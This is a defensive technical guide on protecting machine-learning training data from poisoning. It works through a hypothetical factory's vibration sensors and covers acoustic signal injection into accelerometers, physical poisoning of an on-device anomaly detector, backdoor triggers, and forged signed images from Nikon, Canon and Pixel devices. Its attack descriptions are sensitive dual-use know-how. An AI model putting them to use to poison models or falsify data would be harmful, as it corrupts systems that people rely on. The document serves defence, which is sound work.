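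The follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, added a calibration step in 2018. This step removes a group of honest data, measures how much accuracy changes, and repeats this 20 times. The filter then removes a sensor only if leaving out its data changes accuracy by more than one standard deviation above the average. With this threshold, the method improved accuracy even when 70 percent of the devices were compromised. But if the normal changes follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of honest sensors would exceed the threshold by chance, or 32 of the factory's 200. The factory would need a higher threshold, which would miss more poisoned data.

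With 200 sensors, removing one sensor's data may make too little difference to measure. For large networks, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest picking 10 to 20 sensors at random, training once on their data alone and once with the suspect sensor's data added, and averaging the results over several random picks.

### Working without a trusted set

If no trusted data exist, the team can split each sensor's data at random into a training part and a test part. To evaluate a sensor, the team must remove that sensor's data from both parts. Otherwise the model that learned the poison will score better on the poisoned test data.

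The 2017 paper illustrates this with 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones from a single source. Removing the poisoned points only from the training data lowered the measured accuracy from 82 to 78 percent, although the model had improved. Removing the source from the test data as well raised the measured accuracy to 93 percent, which exposed the source. This test requires a reliable record of where each point came from.

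On the handwritten digits, this version improved accuracy when less than 25 percent of the data was poisoned. At 25 percent it did no better than no defence, although the 2018 paper claims elsewhere that it still helps at that level.

Devices can also work together to defeat the test. In another simulation, device A supplied 40 poisoned points that shifted the boundary between the classes, and device B supplied 40 test points with false labels between the true boundary and the shifted one. Removing A's data moved the boundary back, so the model disagreed with B's false labels. Measured accuracy fell from 89 to 78 percent, which made A appear honest. With points just beyond the shifted boundary, B could instead make an honest device look guilty.

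The proposed remedy is to retest the other devices each time the filter finds a bad one. B's points look like poison, so the filter can catch B and then retest A. For k devices, this takes about k² training runs in the worst case instead of k, or 40,000 instead of 200 for the factory. Starting with the devices whose data lie closest to the shifted boundary should reduce that number. The simulation had only one accomplice, though. If a large share of the sensors colluded, they would also control much of the test data, and the filter might never find a first bad device.

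The factory would have to adapt the method in other ways. In these experiments a compromised device sent only poison, while a careful attacker would mix a little poison with many honest readings. The team should also compare accuracy for each fault as well as overall. Grouping by sensor won't isolate false labels from a dishonest technician, but the signed labels let the team group the data by labeller too. The method can also wrongly reject honest data. If only one sensor monitors a compressor, its readings may not improve the model's accuracy on fans, and without a trusted set the test includes no data from the compressor. An engineer should check what a sensor measures before discarding its data.

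### Weighting data by trust

Instead of keeping or discarding a source, the team can let it influence the model less. Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trust-based Data Weighting in Machine Learning*, gave suspect entries a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 10. If suspect entries make up a share p of the data, their share of the total weight is

p ÷ (p + 10(1 − p))

or about 1 percent when p is 10 percent, and 9 percent when p is half.

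Murphy and colleagues tested this on two public datasets. In one, a model predicted Californian house prices from location and income, and they shifted the recorded locations of some houses two degrees north. In the other, a model predicted the jobs of a Portuguese bank's customers, and they replaced some of the jobs in the training data with random ones. They varied the share of suspect entries from 10 to 90 percent. Weighting generally gave better predictions than either discarding the suspect entries or treating all entries alike. When the suspect share was small, discarding those entries made predictions little or no worse.

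The test favoured weighting. Murphy and colleagues set the weights knowing which portion they had tampered with, whereas a real team has to guess. In the housing data, they moved only about half of the entries in the suspect portion, so the rest were still accurate. The changes were also random, while an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

Weighting is therefore reasonable for the factory's old unsigned recordings, which are probably mostly genuine and contain faults that the new sensors haven't yet recorded. It is a poor choice for data that failed a signature check, because an attacker who can add data freely can offset a tenfold lower weight by sending ten times as many false examples.

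## Checking the physical measurement behind the signature

A recording can pass every check on the factory's server and still be false, because an attacker can change the physical conditions the sensor measures without tampering with the sensor, its key or its software.

### Staged scenes and signal injection

In a **staged scene**, the sensor works correctly, but somebody has arranged what it measures. For example, a camera may be facing a screen, or a thermometer may have a heat source beside it. **Signal injection** means using sound, light or electromagnetic waves to make a sensor record something that did not happen. For example, an accelerometer on a smoothly running fan may record a shake. A better-built sensor can resist injected signals, but it will still record a staged scene.

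In April 2026, Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported a suspected case of staging in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Users of a betting site had twice won money on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris, as measured by a Météo-France sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April the sensor's reading suddenly rose above any other in the city, and one user won $21,398, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meteorologists decided that the rise could not be natural. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), technicians then examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency complained to the police. Suggestions that someone used a hair dryer or a lighter were guesses. Nobody was training a model on these readings, but if the sensor had signed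 them, every signature would have been valid.

Signal injection takes more knowledge. Sound at the right pitch makes the tiny mass inside an accelerometer resonate. In 2017 Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, showed that the false motion simply adds to the true motion:

measured acceleration = true acceleration + A × cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the pitch of the sound, A is the strength of its effect on the mass, and φ is its timing.

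The sensor's filter should remove the false part, because f is far above any vibration the sensor is meant to measure. Two flaws can let it through. If the filter is weak, the converter takes too few samples to follow the fast vibration and records a slow one instead, much as a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly. This is called aliasing, and the recorded frequency is

|f − k × sampling rate|

where k is the whole number that gives the smallest result. A vibration of 103 cycles a second, sampled 100 times a second, looks like 3 cycles a second. The other flaw is an amplifier that overloads and clips one side of the wave more than the other. This produces a false constant acceleration, which the filter can't remove because it is no longer fast.

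Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Fifteen had the filter flaw and 13 had the amplifier flaw. The researchers also made a motionless fitness tracker count 2,100 steps in 40 minutes, and used a music file playing on a phone to control the phone's own accelerometer. An attacker may therefore not need to enter a building that already has a speaker in it.

Other sensors have similar weaknesses. The table gives the greatest distances at which published attacks worked, mostly from the review by Xiao and colleagues:

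| Sensor | Injected signal | Effect | Greatest distance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer or gyroscope | Sound | False motion | 7.7 m | Finding the pitch at which that model resonates |
| Microphone | Ultrasound | False speech or noise | About 20 m | Longer range needs bulkier equipment |
| Microphone | Laser light | False speech | 110 m | Keeping the beam on the target |
| Camera | Laser light | A blinded image | More than 10 m | Keeping the beam on the target |

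*Light Commands* (2020) reports the laser attack on microphones and its 110-metre range. Cameras with motorised stabilisers are also sensitive to sound, and *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that makes such a camera's tracking software switch to the wrong target. A buyer can't look up these weaknesses, because manufacturers test sensors mainly for accuracy with ordinary signals and don't list unintended responses in datasheets.

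### Training a detector to accept a fault

These attacks all falsify live readings, but in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) used sound to poison training, with equipment much like the factory's. They glued two identical cooling fans together, fixed a weight to one blade of the upper fan, and mounted an ADXL345 accelerometer on top. They ran only the balanced fan for the normal state and only the weighted fan for the fault. The sensor took 100 readings a second, and software converted every 800 readings into a spectrum. The fault appeared as an extra peak at about 3 vibrations a second.

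The detector was a small neural network that learned to reproduce the spectra it received. It reproduced familiar spectra well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error meant a fault. It learned in place, from whatever the sensor measured during a training period when the user was supposed to run the machine normally.

Some machines have several normal states, such as a fan with two speeds, so the detector could add networks by itself. It kept one running average of the spectra it had trained on and another of the spectra that arrived later. When the two averages moved too far apart, it concluded that conditions had drifted and trained a new network on the new data. In use, it took the result of whichever network fitted best:

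verdict = "normal" if the smallest error of any network is below the threshold

During the attack, only the balanced fan ran. After the first network had learned its vibration, the researchers played a sound that gave the accelerometer's readings the same extra peak as the fault. The drift measure crossed its limit, and the detector trained a second network on the false readings. When the researchers later turned off the sound and ran the weighted fan, the second network reproduced its spectrum well and the detector reported "normal". Without the attack, the detector had correctly reported the same fault as abnormal.

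Automatic drift detection stored the false pattern in a separate network and left the first one intact, so the healthy fan still passed and the user had no reason to suspect anything. The attack doesn't require drift detection, though, because the same researchers had already fooled a simpler detector with only one network.

The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Ino and colleagues tested one fan set-up and one fault, chose the error threshold by hand, and gave no success rate. The attack used audible sound, though ultrasound also affected the sensor less strongly. The attacker had to know how the fault would appear in the sensor's readings, and the user never looked at the training data. An engineer who noticed two normal states in the data from a single-speed fan might have investigated.

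Signing at the sensor would not have changed the outcome. The sound moved the accelerometer's mass before the sensor produced a reading, so even a signing unit on the same chip would have signed the false readings. The device would also have passed attestation and produced a valid proof of execution, which is why SLAPP's designers exclude physical attacks.

Ino and colleagues limit the threat to devices that learn on site, which seems too narrow. The same recordings could also poison central training if the factory collected them for that purpose, because they would arrive labeled "healthy", which correctly describes the fan but not the recording. The attacker would probably need more of them, since they would compete with genuine recordings of unbalanced fans.

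### Physical poisoning since the fan experiment

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack on a model that recognises how a radio transmitter encodes its signal. The attacker shapes the transmission so that the transmitter's own amplifier distorts it, and the distortion becomes a hidden trigger in the data the receiver collects. A receiver that signs its data would sign this poison too. The attack is closer to a staged scene than to signal injection, because the receiver accurately records a real transmission.

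Many attacks described as physical would be easier to detect with signatures, because only the trigger is physical. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), the attacker poisons the training images with invisible digital changes, then shows the trained model a real object as the trigger. If the cameras had signed those images, the changes would have invalidated the signatures. *LaserGuider* (2024) uses laser light as its trigger and mixes poisoned samples into the training set. Signatures would expose samples altered after capture, but not photographs of a real laser spot.

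Research still tends to treat false sensor readings and poisoned training data separately. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes them as separate chains of failure, one starting at the sensor and the other in a training set or software update. It presents these chains as illustrations, not a full classification. The fan experiment links the two. There is therefore strong evidence that attackers can fool many kinds of sensor, but much less evidence about how well this poisons a model.

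### Shielding, filtering and random sampling

Shielding can be very effective against electromagnetic waves. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which even a shield with large gaps reduced the injected signal by 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its amplitude. A filter on a Bluetooth headset achieved the same reduction.

Sound is harder to block. Foam around a hard disk protected it from some sounds but not from low-pitched ones, and made it 10°C hotter. *Banshee* adds that isolation makes a camera heavier and more expensive, and that a strong enough sound may still get through. A shield must also let in whatever the sensor measures, so soundproofing won't work for a microphone. In the factory, foam could cover the top of a vibration sensor, but foam underneath would have the same effect as the rubber pad in the earlier example.

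Better filtering inside the chip would help more. Most of the accelerometers in the 2017 tests sampled fewer than 1,500 times a second, so they could measure only vibrations below 750 Hz, while most resonated above 2,500 Hz. A filter could use that gap to block the resonant frequencies and keep the measurable ones. The amplifier also needs enough range to avoid clipping, which a filter placed after it can't undo. The factory would have to buy new sensors to get either improvement. It would also have to trust whoever made them, since *SenTrojan* describes a malicious analogue circuit, built in before delivery, that can make an otherwise resistant sensor respond to an attacker's signal.

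Randomised sampling is a cheaper defence because it needs only new software. The device adds a random delay of up to one cycle of the resonant pitch before each sample. The false vibration is then as likely to push a sample up as down, so averaging n samples shrinks it by a factor of about √n, or about ten for 100 samples. The true vibration changes little during such a short delay, so averaging leaves it mostly intact.

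Trippel and colleagues tried this defence on two accelerometers and greatly reduced the false signal, but it works only against the filter flaw, and 13 of their 20 models had the amplifier flaw. The software must also control when each sample is taken, so the factory couldn't add this defence to digital accelerometers such as the ADXL345, which do their own sampling. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) warns that random delays can also make the measurements less accurate.

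None of these methods reveals a staged scene. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen also found that most proposed defences against signal injection had not been tested in practice.

### One, two or three sensors on each machine

Comparing a sensor's readings with those of other sensors works against both staging and injection, provided that the attacker can't fool all of them. In Paris, the airport reading looked wrong next to readings from the city's other thermometers. The factory, however, has to compare sensors on the same machine, because a failing fan should differ from the healthy one beside it, and a rule that discards unusual fans would discard the faults.

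Suppose the attacker wants false recordings from 4 to 10 of the 200 machines, which is 2 to 5 percent of the data. The number of sensors to fool depends on the rule for combining them:

| Sensors per machine | Rule | Fooled at once to insert a false recording | Fooled to lose a true recording | Total for 4 to 10 machines, if attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Accept it | 1 | 1 | 4 to 10 |
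| Two | Accept if they agree | 2 | 1 | 8 to 20 |
| Three | Accept the middle value | 2 | 2 | 8 to 20 |
| Three | Accept only if all agree | 3 | 1 | 12 to 30 |

With two sensors, the server can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right. An attacker can fool one sensor on each failing fan and get the fault recordings quarantined. A third sensor fixes this if the server takes the middle value. Say two honest sensors measure the 25-per-second peak at 0.50 g and 0.54 g. Whatever the third reports, the middle value stays between 0.50 and 0.54. The server should compare these peaks rather than individual readings, because sensors in different places on a fan don't move the same way at the same moment.

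In general, taking the middle value tolerates f fooled sensors if the machine has at least

2f + 1

of them. But the table assumes that the attacker must fool each sensor separately. If all three are the same model, one sound might disturb them all. Some gyroscopes already contain a second, identical mass to cancel unwanted vibration, and they remain vulnerable to ultrasound. Xiao and colleagues note that different types of motion sensor usually resonate at different pitches, so mixing models forces the attacker to play several sounds at once. They also suggest putting several sensing masses with different resonances in one accelerometer, which would take up less space than three sensors.

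Shared wiring is another common weakness. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes how attackers can alter sensor readings through power and ground wires, even from another room. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider redundancy ineffective against signals that travel along the supply. Batteries or separate supplies would help, and buying from different manufacturers would reduce the risk of a shared hidden circuit. But a clamped weight defeats any number of sensors on the same fan, because the fan really is shaking.

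Tripling the sensors would mean buying 400 more, and Xiao and colleagues rate redundancy as expensive to install and maintain. The factory could start with the machines whose faults are rarest. It could also add a different kind of sensor, such as a microphone to detect the pitch that disturbs the accelerometer. The microphone may cause false alarms in a noisy factory, and it would miss an attack through the power supply, which would make no sound.

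The software that combines readings from different sensors needs checking too. It often gives more weight to whichever sensor seems most reliable, so an attacker can control the result by fooling that one. Researchers did this to a self-driving system that combined satellite positioning, laser ranging and motion sensors. When the laser and motion readings became uncertain, the system relied on the satellite position, which the attacker could falsify.

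Checking a single sensor for unusual readings is much weaker. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) points out that an attacker who can replace the readings completely can replay earlier genuine ones, which won't look unusual. *Banshee* proposes comparing a camera's motion sensor with the motion visible in its pictures. The two normally agree but diverge when sound disturbs the motion sensor. The comparison requires computation but no extra hardware, and an attacker would have to falsify both the sensor readings and the pictures consistently to defeat it.

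### Challenging the environment

A verifier can also make an unpredictable change and check whether it appears in the sensor's readings. Some sensors emit a signal and measure its return. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) is based on switching off that signal at random moments. The sensor should then measure nothing, so anything it does measure must come from elsewhere. An attacker can't instantly detect that the signal is off and stop transmitting, so a sensor that samples fast enough will pick up the attacker's signal. Critics replied that sampling at the required speed may be too expensive, and that an attacker who reacts faster than the sensor samples would escape detection.

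Another method, which Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe, suits sensors that emit nothing. The device switches the sensor itself on and off in a secret pattern of n bits for each reading, which takes 2n samples. An injected signal shows up while the sensor is off, unless the attacker guesses the whole pattern, which has a probability of

2⁻ⁿ

With n = 10, that is about one in a thousand, and a factory sensor would have to take 2,000 samples a second instead of 100. The method detects electromagnetic signals in the wiring. It probably wouldn't detect sound that shakes the sensing mass, because that false signal would disappear along with the true one whenever the sensor was off.

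Wu, Quintão Pereira and colleagues (2017), in *New Directions*, propose sending known signals through the environment. In the factory, a small motor could tap each fan's housing in a secret pattern, and the server could check the recording for the taps. This would expose a sensor that someone had moved to another fan, and perhaps one on a rubber pad. It would not expose injected sound, which adds to the true vibration without replacing it, so the recording would still contain the taps and pass.

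An attacker can also comply most of the time. If he falsifies a share q of the data, the average match with the secret pattern is roughly

(1 − q) × match in genuine data + q × match in false data

If the genuine data match almost perfectly and the false data don't match at all, falsifying 10 percent of the data lowers the average match only to 0.9. The server should therefore check each window separately.

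Stopping the fan briefly at random times is a better test for injected sound. With both fans off, Ino and colleagues' accelerometer recorded almost no background vibration, so the attack stood out. The factory would lose a little running time, and vibration from nearby machines could cause false alarms. An attacker who can see or hear the fan stop could turn off the speaker, but a stop of a few seconds leaves little time to react.

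Wu and colleagues also point to signals that are already present, such as the frequency of mains electricity. It varies slightly around 50 or 60 cycles a second, in almost the same way across a whole grid, and audio and video recordings can pick it up. A verifier can check when a recording was made by comparing it with the grid's frequency history. This could expose an old recording passed off as new, but not a scene staged and recorded today, because its signal would match the grid's current frequency. Wu and colleagues present their framework as a research direction, not a tested product.

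### Depth against photographed screens

A depth sensor could reveal some staged photographs, such as a picture of a street scene shown on a screen. A real street has objects at many distances, while every point on a flat screen half a metre away is at nearly the same distance. This extends Friedman's idea of recording the lens's focusing distance. The camera would need the extra sensor and would have to sign the depth map together with the picture, or an attacker could attach a depth map from another scene. The check would also raise false alarms for genuine pictures of flat things, such as posters and walls.

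Feng and colleagues describe how attackers can also fool depth sensors, for instance by sending laser pulses that add false points or hide real objects. Most people would find it easier to stage a physical scene. A contributor who parks a real truck in front of the camera, or makes a convincing model of one, gets a picture with believable depth.

### Combining data when a few devices are false

Even after these checks, some false devices will remain, so the training method should limit each one's influence. An ordinary average does this poorly. If 199 meters report 1 kilowatt and one reports 1,000, the average is almost 6 kilowatts, but the median, or middle value, is still 1. A trimmed mean, which drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is another option. In federated learning, the server can apply either method to each weight in the models the devices return.

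Both methods need a majority of honest devices, and even a minority can shift the result. Suppose a share ε of the devices are false and all report high values. The median then falls at the position

0.5 ÷ (1 − ε)

among the honest values, counting from the lowest. If those values follow a bell curve, 5 percent of false devices move the median by 0.07 standard deviations, 20 percent by 0.32, and 40 percent by almost a full standard deviation. An attacker who stays within the normal range can cause this shift without standing out. In the Sentinel tests, targeted attacks nearly always got past a common statistical defence.

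The calculation takes little computing power, but it can penalize accurate sensors on unusual machines. The only sensor on a compressor, for example, may look like an outlier among sensors on 199 fans. Grouping similar machines solves that problem, but fewer fooled sensors are then needed to form a majority. If the factory has 12 fans of one rare model, seven fooled sensors are a majority in that group, although they are 3.5 percent of all the sensors. Filtering by source has the same weakness when most of the evidence about a fault comes from fooled sensors.

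A detector that learns from a single sensor cannot compare its readings with those of a group. Ino and colleagues note that most defences against poisoning assume training in the cloud or on stored batches of data, and that small devices lack the computing power to run them. A simple precaution for a detector like theirs is to have a person inspect the machine before approving each new normal state. An attacker could still get around this check by slowly changing the sound during the first training period, so that the detector never finds a second state to report.

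## Handling devices that sign false data

Some false data will carry valid signatures despite these precautions, so the operator needs a plan for when a trusted device is found to have signed it. Nikon had to improvise such a plan in September 2025, nine days after it first offered signing in a camera.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6 III camera. The update added a beta service that signed photos in the C2PA format. Adam Horshack, a photographer, owned two of these cameras and turned on signing in only one.

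PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes a photographer's experiment with two cameras, only one of which could sign images. He used the non-signing camera to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then moved the memory card to the signing camera, whose multiple-exposure function can overlay a new photo on a stored one. He chose the graphic as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. The resulting image showed only the graphic, but the camera signed it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site accepted it.

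Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Horshack then wrote a program that encodes ordinary image files in Nikon's raw format, and his camera signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He says in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* that the picture was a direct digital copy, not a photo of a screen, and that his rough conversion spoiled the colours. Later that month, Nikon told its registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension.

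Horshack's exploit worked because the camera signed the output of its multiple-exposure function without checking where the input came from. The exploit didn't break any cryptography. The key never left the camera, and the signature matched the file. The function was no secret, since a few years earlier Horshack had published a way to use it to overlay composition grids.

PetaPixel suggested that the multiple-exposure function should refuse unsigned images, and Horshack suggested that the camera shouldn't sign multiple exposures at all. Another option is for the camera to sign an accurate description of the image. C2PA has separate terms for a photo captured by a camera and for a composite whose parts may include AI-generated material. Someone collecting training photos could then accept the captured photos and reject the composites.

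Nikon hasn't announced a repair. Its next update for the camera came in October 2026, and the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't mention signing. The service had not returned by 2 December 2026, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

Other manufacturers have continued to offer image signing. Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026, and Leica sells several cameras that sign. Sony opened its service to individual photographers in December, for $24.99 a year. Sony's cameras record depth at the moment of exposure to detect photographs of screens, but Stout notes that this check is sometimes inconclusive. A data buyer should treat an "undetermined" result as a failure, because otherwise a picture with no usable depth data could be accepted.

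InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the picture under an Apple signature. An image imported from a memory card would have no sensor signature, so Horshack's method should fail if the servers check for one. Developers pointed out that someone could still photograph a screen.

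### Stolen keys and misused keys

In the attacks on Canon and Nikon cameras around 2010, by contrast, the security firm ElcomSoft extracted the keys from the cameras. It announced the first result in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* on 30 November 2010. Canon's cameras authenticated photos with a secret key. In the second version of the system, every camera of the same model shared one key, Computerworld reported, and the camera kept a readable copy in working memory. ElcomSoft had extracted the keys of ten models, according to the vulnerability database GCVE, and Canon's own checking software accepted photos forged with such keys.

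An official security evaluation had not prevented this. Canon's system, tested with the EOS-1D Mark III, had held a Common Criteria certificate since August 2007, according to the sec-certs database. The certificate was at EAL2, the second lowest of seven levels. ElcomSoft also extracted Nikon's signing key in April 2011, according to The Digital Picture's *Nikon Image Authentication System Vulnerability Discovered* (2011).

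A forger can also use a key without extracting it. The Pixel phone's security chip is designed never to release its private keys, but *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) describes attacks that made Pixel phones sign forged images anyway. An intruder who controls the operating system can have the chip sign a file, and attestation doesn't reveal the intrusion. Buchanan's first attack used hardware, but by August 2026 public software attacks worked even on fully updated phones. The Pixel camera has C2PA's highest assurance level, so even that level doesn't give a data buyer good reason to skip other checks.

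| | Extracted shared key (Canon, 2010) | Unchecked input (Nikon, 2025) | Misused protected key (Pixel, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forger needs | Access to one camera of the model, once | A camera with a valid certificate | Control of a phone's operating system |
| Scale | Unlimited forgeries on any computer, in the name of any camera of that model | One exposure per forgery, on that camera | Any number of files while the phone is compromised |
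| Repair | New cameras, according to ElcomSoft's view that the design can't be fixed | New firmware and new certificates | Updates for software bugs, but most of the hardware weaknesses remain |

The Nikon flaw was therefore much easier to repair than the Canon one, at least in principle. But a repair applies only to future photos. New firmware and new keys don't help anyone distinguish genuine photos from forgeries that the old system has already signed.

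### Why revocation is slow and blunt

Suspending the service only stopped Nikon's customers from installing new certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, a camera that already had a certificate kept signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. A forger could therefore keep signing false images by leaving the camera offline.

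Revoking the certificates should have caused these cameras' signatures to be rejected, but common verification tools didn't check whether a certificate was still valid. When Horshack made them check, they rejected his forgeries. He then requested that one tool run this check by default.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference*, which documents the initiative's checking software, still lists the live check as off by default. Turning it on may not be enough, because a photo can carry a stored response about its certificate's status, and the software normally uses that response before it requests a new one. If the issuer gave the response before revoking the certificate, the software could still accept the photo. A second setting makes the software contact the issuer first, but it falls back on the stored response if the request fails. A training team should use that second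 setting and quarantine any photo for which the software gets no fresh response.

A verifier without a connection has to rely on its last copy of the revocation list, so the total delay is

time to discover the problem + time to publish the revocation + time until the verifier updates

A gateway that updates its list once a month could accept forgeries for a month after others stop. Lists also take up memory and bandwidth. *C509 Revocation* (Liao, 2026) proposes more compact formats for small devices. The factory has an easier job because one server checks all 200 sensors and can remove a key from its list in seconds, but the factory still has to notify every company that bought the data.

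Revocation also harms honest users. Nikon notified early customers that their photos' credentials were no longer proof of provenance, although most of these customers had presumably never misused the camera. If the factory revoked all 200 sensors because an attacker had misused five, it would discard 39 honest recordings for each false one.

### What trusted time can save

An independent record of time can rescue some of the honest data. The factory's server records when each hour of readings arrives, so it can apply this rule:

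keep the hour if its arrival time < the earliest possible time of the compromise

An intruder who takes over a sensor in September can't backdate a reading's arrival to May. But the rule also excludes some genuine data. If an offline sensor records an hour of data on 8 June and uploads it on 12 June, the server can prove only that the data existed by 12 June.

For photos, an independent timestamping service can do the same job by signing the photo's hash and the current time. Without such a timestamp, the C2PA software judges revocation by the rules for the current time, according to source code comments in *c2pa 0.85.1* on docs.rs. A revocation today could therefore invalidate honest photos from years ago. The software can add a timestamp after a device has signed offline, but this only proves that the photo existed at the time of the timestamp.

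Sometimes there is no date before which a device's signatures can be trusted. Nikon's flaw was present from the first day of the service, so even a perfect timestamp couldn't show that a photo predated the flaw. Canon's customers had the same problem, since somebody could have extracted a camera model's key soon after the camera went on sale.

A timestamp also protects only what the signature covers. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) describes photographing a lottery ticket before a draw, getting a genuine timestamp from a trusted service, and editing in the winning numbers after the draw. The edited photo still passed because Buchanan had excluded the whole file from the hash. C2PA lets signers exclude parts of a file because some formats need small corrections after signing. In October 2026, none of the checking tools Buchanan could find gave a warning. The proposed remedy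 is a fixed list of the parts that each format may exclude. The factory can avoid the problem by having its server hash the complete readings, regardless of the coverage specified in the message.

### Tests before deployment

Horshack needed only a second camera, a memory card and a lens cap for the first forgery. The factory can copy the method by taking recordings from an unenrolled sensor and trying every way it can think of to get an enrolled sensor to sign them.

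| Area | Test on a vibration sensor | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that feed the signer | Send a known false pattern through each one, including self-test, calibration and the resending of stored readings | The sensor signs data as live only if they came straight from the accelerometer |
| Imported files | Copy another sensor's recording into its storage | The sensor refuses to sign it, or signs it as imported |
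| Debug port | Connect a debugger to a finished unit | The connection fails, or the next attestation reports it and the server quarantines the data |
| Updates and rollback | Install an unapproved version, then a genuine old one, and cut the power during an update | The sensor refuses both versions and restarts with approved software |
| Failed checks | Corrupt a stored window, stop the clock and make an attestation fail | The sensor stops signing or marks the fault, and the server quarantines or rejects the data |
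| Coverage | Change each byte of a window and each field of the hourly message in turn | The server detects every change |
| Revocation | Revoke one sensor while a test verifier is offline | The server rejects new data at once, and the offline verifier stops accepting data when its list is too old |

The first row takes the most work because somebody has to list all the functions. Many accelerometers have a self-test that moves the sensing mass electrically. The resulting readings look like real shaking, so if the sensor signed them as live data, malware could use the self-test to fake vibration without touching the signing code. The function that resends readings after a power cut is also worth checking, since it takes its data from storage, as Nikon's multiple-exposure function did.

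The response to a failed check needs as much care as the check itself. Engineers don't like to lose data, so they may program a sensor to log an error and keep signing. An attacker can then get past the check just by causing the error.

The team should repeat the tests after every firmware update. An update that adds a harmless function may also open a route to the signer, and one that adds signing, like Nikon's, can turn an old function into a weakness. heise online's *Photo news* argues that camera makers should work together to check new firmware for such gaps, even if this delays a launch. That seems sensible, because the designer of a function tends to test its intended uses.

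A device that passes all these tests may still have a route they missed. Reducing the number of routes is more reliable than testing for them, which is another reason to have the protected code read the accelerometer directly and reject data from any other source.

### One compromised sensor

Suppose that on 20 November a technician finds a badly unbalanced fan that the detector has rated healthy for weeks. A handheld meter shows twice the vibration that sensor 117 reports. The sensor's signatures are valid, and it passed its last attestation.

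The factory first stops accepting data from sensor 117, revokes its key and cancels the next training run. Nobody should restart the sensor yet, because that would erase its working memory, which may hold the only traces of an intruder who hijacked the running program. The debug port was closed to keep attackers out, and this may also prevent investigators from reading that memory.

Next, the team uses the signed dataset and its provenance records to find everything derived from the sensor's data, including spectra and models. The search has to cover the test set and the labels for other machines. If technicians skipped fans that the detector classified as healthy, some recordings may be labeled "healthy" only because nobody inspected the fans.

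The hardest step is to decide when the compromise began. The team has three clues:

| Possible start | Evidence | Days of data to remove | Share of a year's data from all 200 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | An update installed the radio code with the bug | 163 | 0.22% |
| 1 August | The sensor agreed with a handheld meter | 111 | 0.15% |
| 3 September | The gateway logged its first overlong message | 78 | 0.11% |

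The first sign of an attack dates from September, but an intruder could have deleted earlier entries from the gateway's log. The August comparison is also weak evidence, because the fan was healthy then and malware that halves only the readings of failing fans would have passed. The team should therefore exclude the sensor's data from 10 June onward, when this attack first became possible. This removes an extra 85 days of one sensor's data, or 0.12 percent of the year's total.

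The suspect data comes to 163 × 10,800 = 1,760,400 windows. The team should keep these windows in a separate archive as evidence but remove them from the training and test sets. It shouldn't repair them by doubling the values, because nobody knows which values the malware changed. After removing them, it should check that enough examples of each fault remain.

If the factory trains a new model on the first of each month, using all the data so far, the five models from July to November are suspect. It can restore the June model the same day, though that model's training data doesn't cover the machines and faults of the past five months. Meanwhile, the team trains a replacement on the cleaned data. Training should start from scratch or from the June model, not from November's, because in experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

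The team can then compare the new model with November's on recordings that people have checked by hand, with separate results for each fault. A large difference on unbalanced fans would suggest that the false readings had damaged the November model. Even if the difference is small, that model could still contain a hidden trigger.

### A flaw in all 200 sensors

Now suppose that all 200 sensors installed the same update on 10 June. Applying the same rule to all of them would remove

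163 ÷ 365 = 45 percent

of the year's data, including every fault since the spring. Caution is no longer cheap, so the team has to sort the sensors by evidence.

If only one gateway logged overlong messages, the 20 sensors behind it are the obvious ones to remove, and they account for 4.5 percent of the year's data. The other 180 are harder to judge, because an attacker with a transmitter could have reached them without using a gateway. The team should keep readings from those 180 since June out of the test set and give them less weight in training, as with the old unsigned recordings.

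Maintenance notes can help clear some of the sensors. For each fault that a technician confirmed after 10 June, the team can compare the recorded vibration with that of similar faults before the update. If unbalanced fans used to peak at about 0.5 g and one sensor now shows 0.25 g, that sensor needs a closer look. The comparison can't clear a sensor whose machine never failed, but false data from that sensor would also have concealed fewer faults.

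Nikon couldn't sort its customers' photos like this, because it had no independent record of what each camera had seen.

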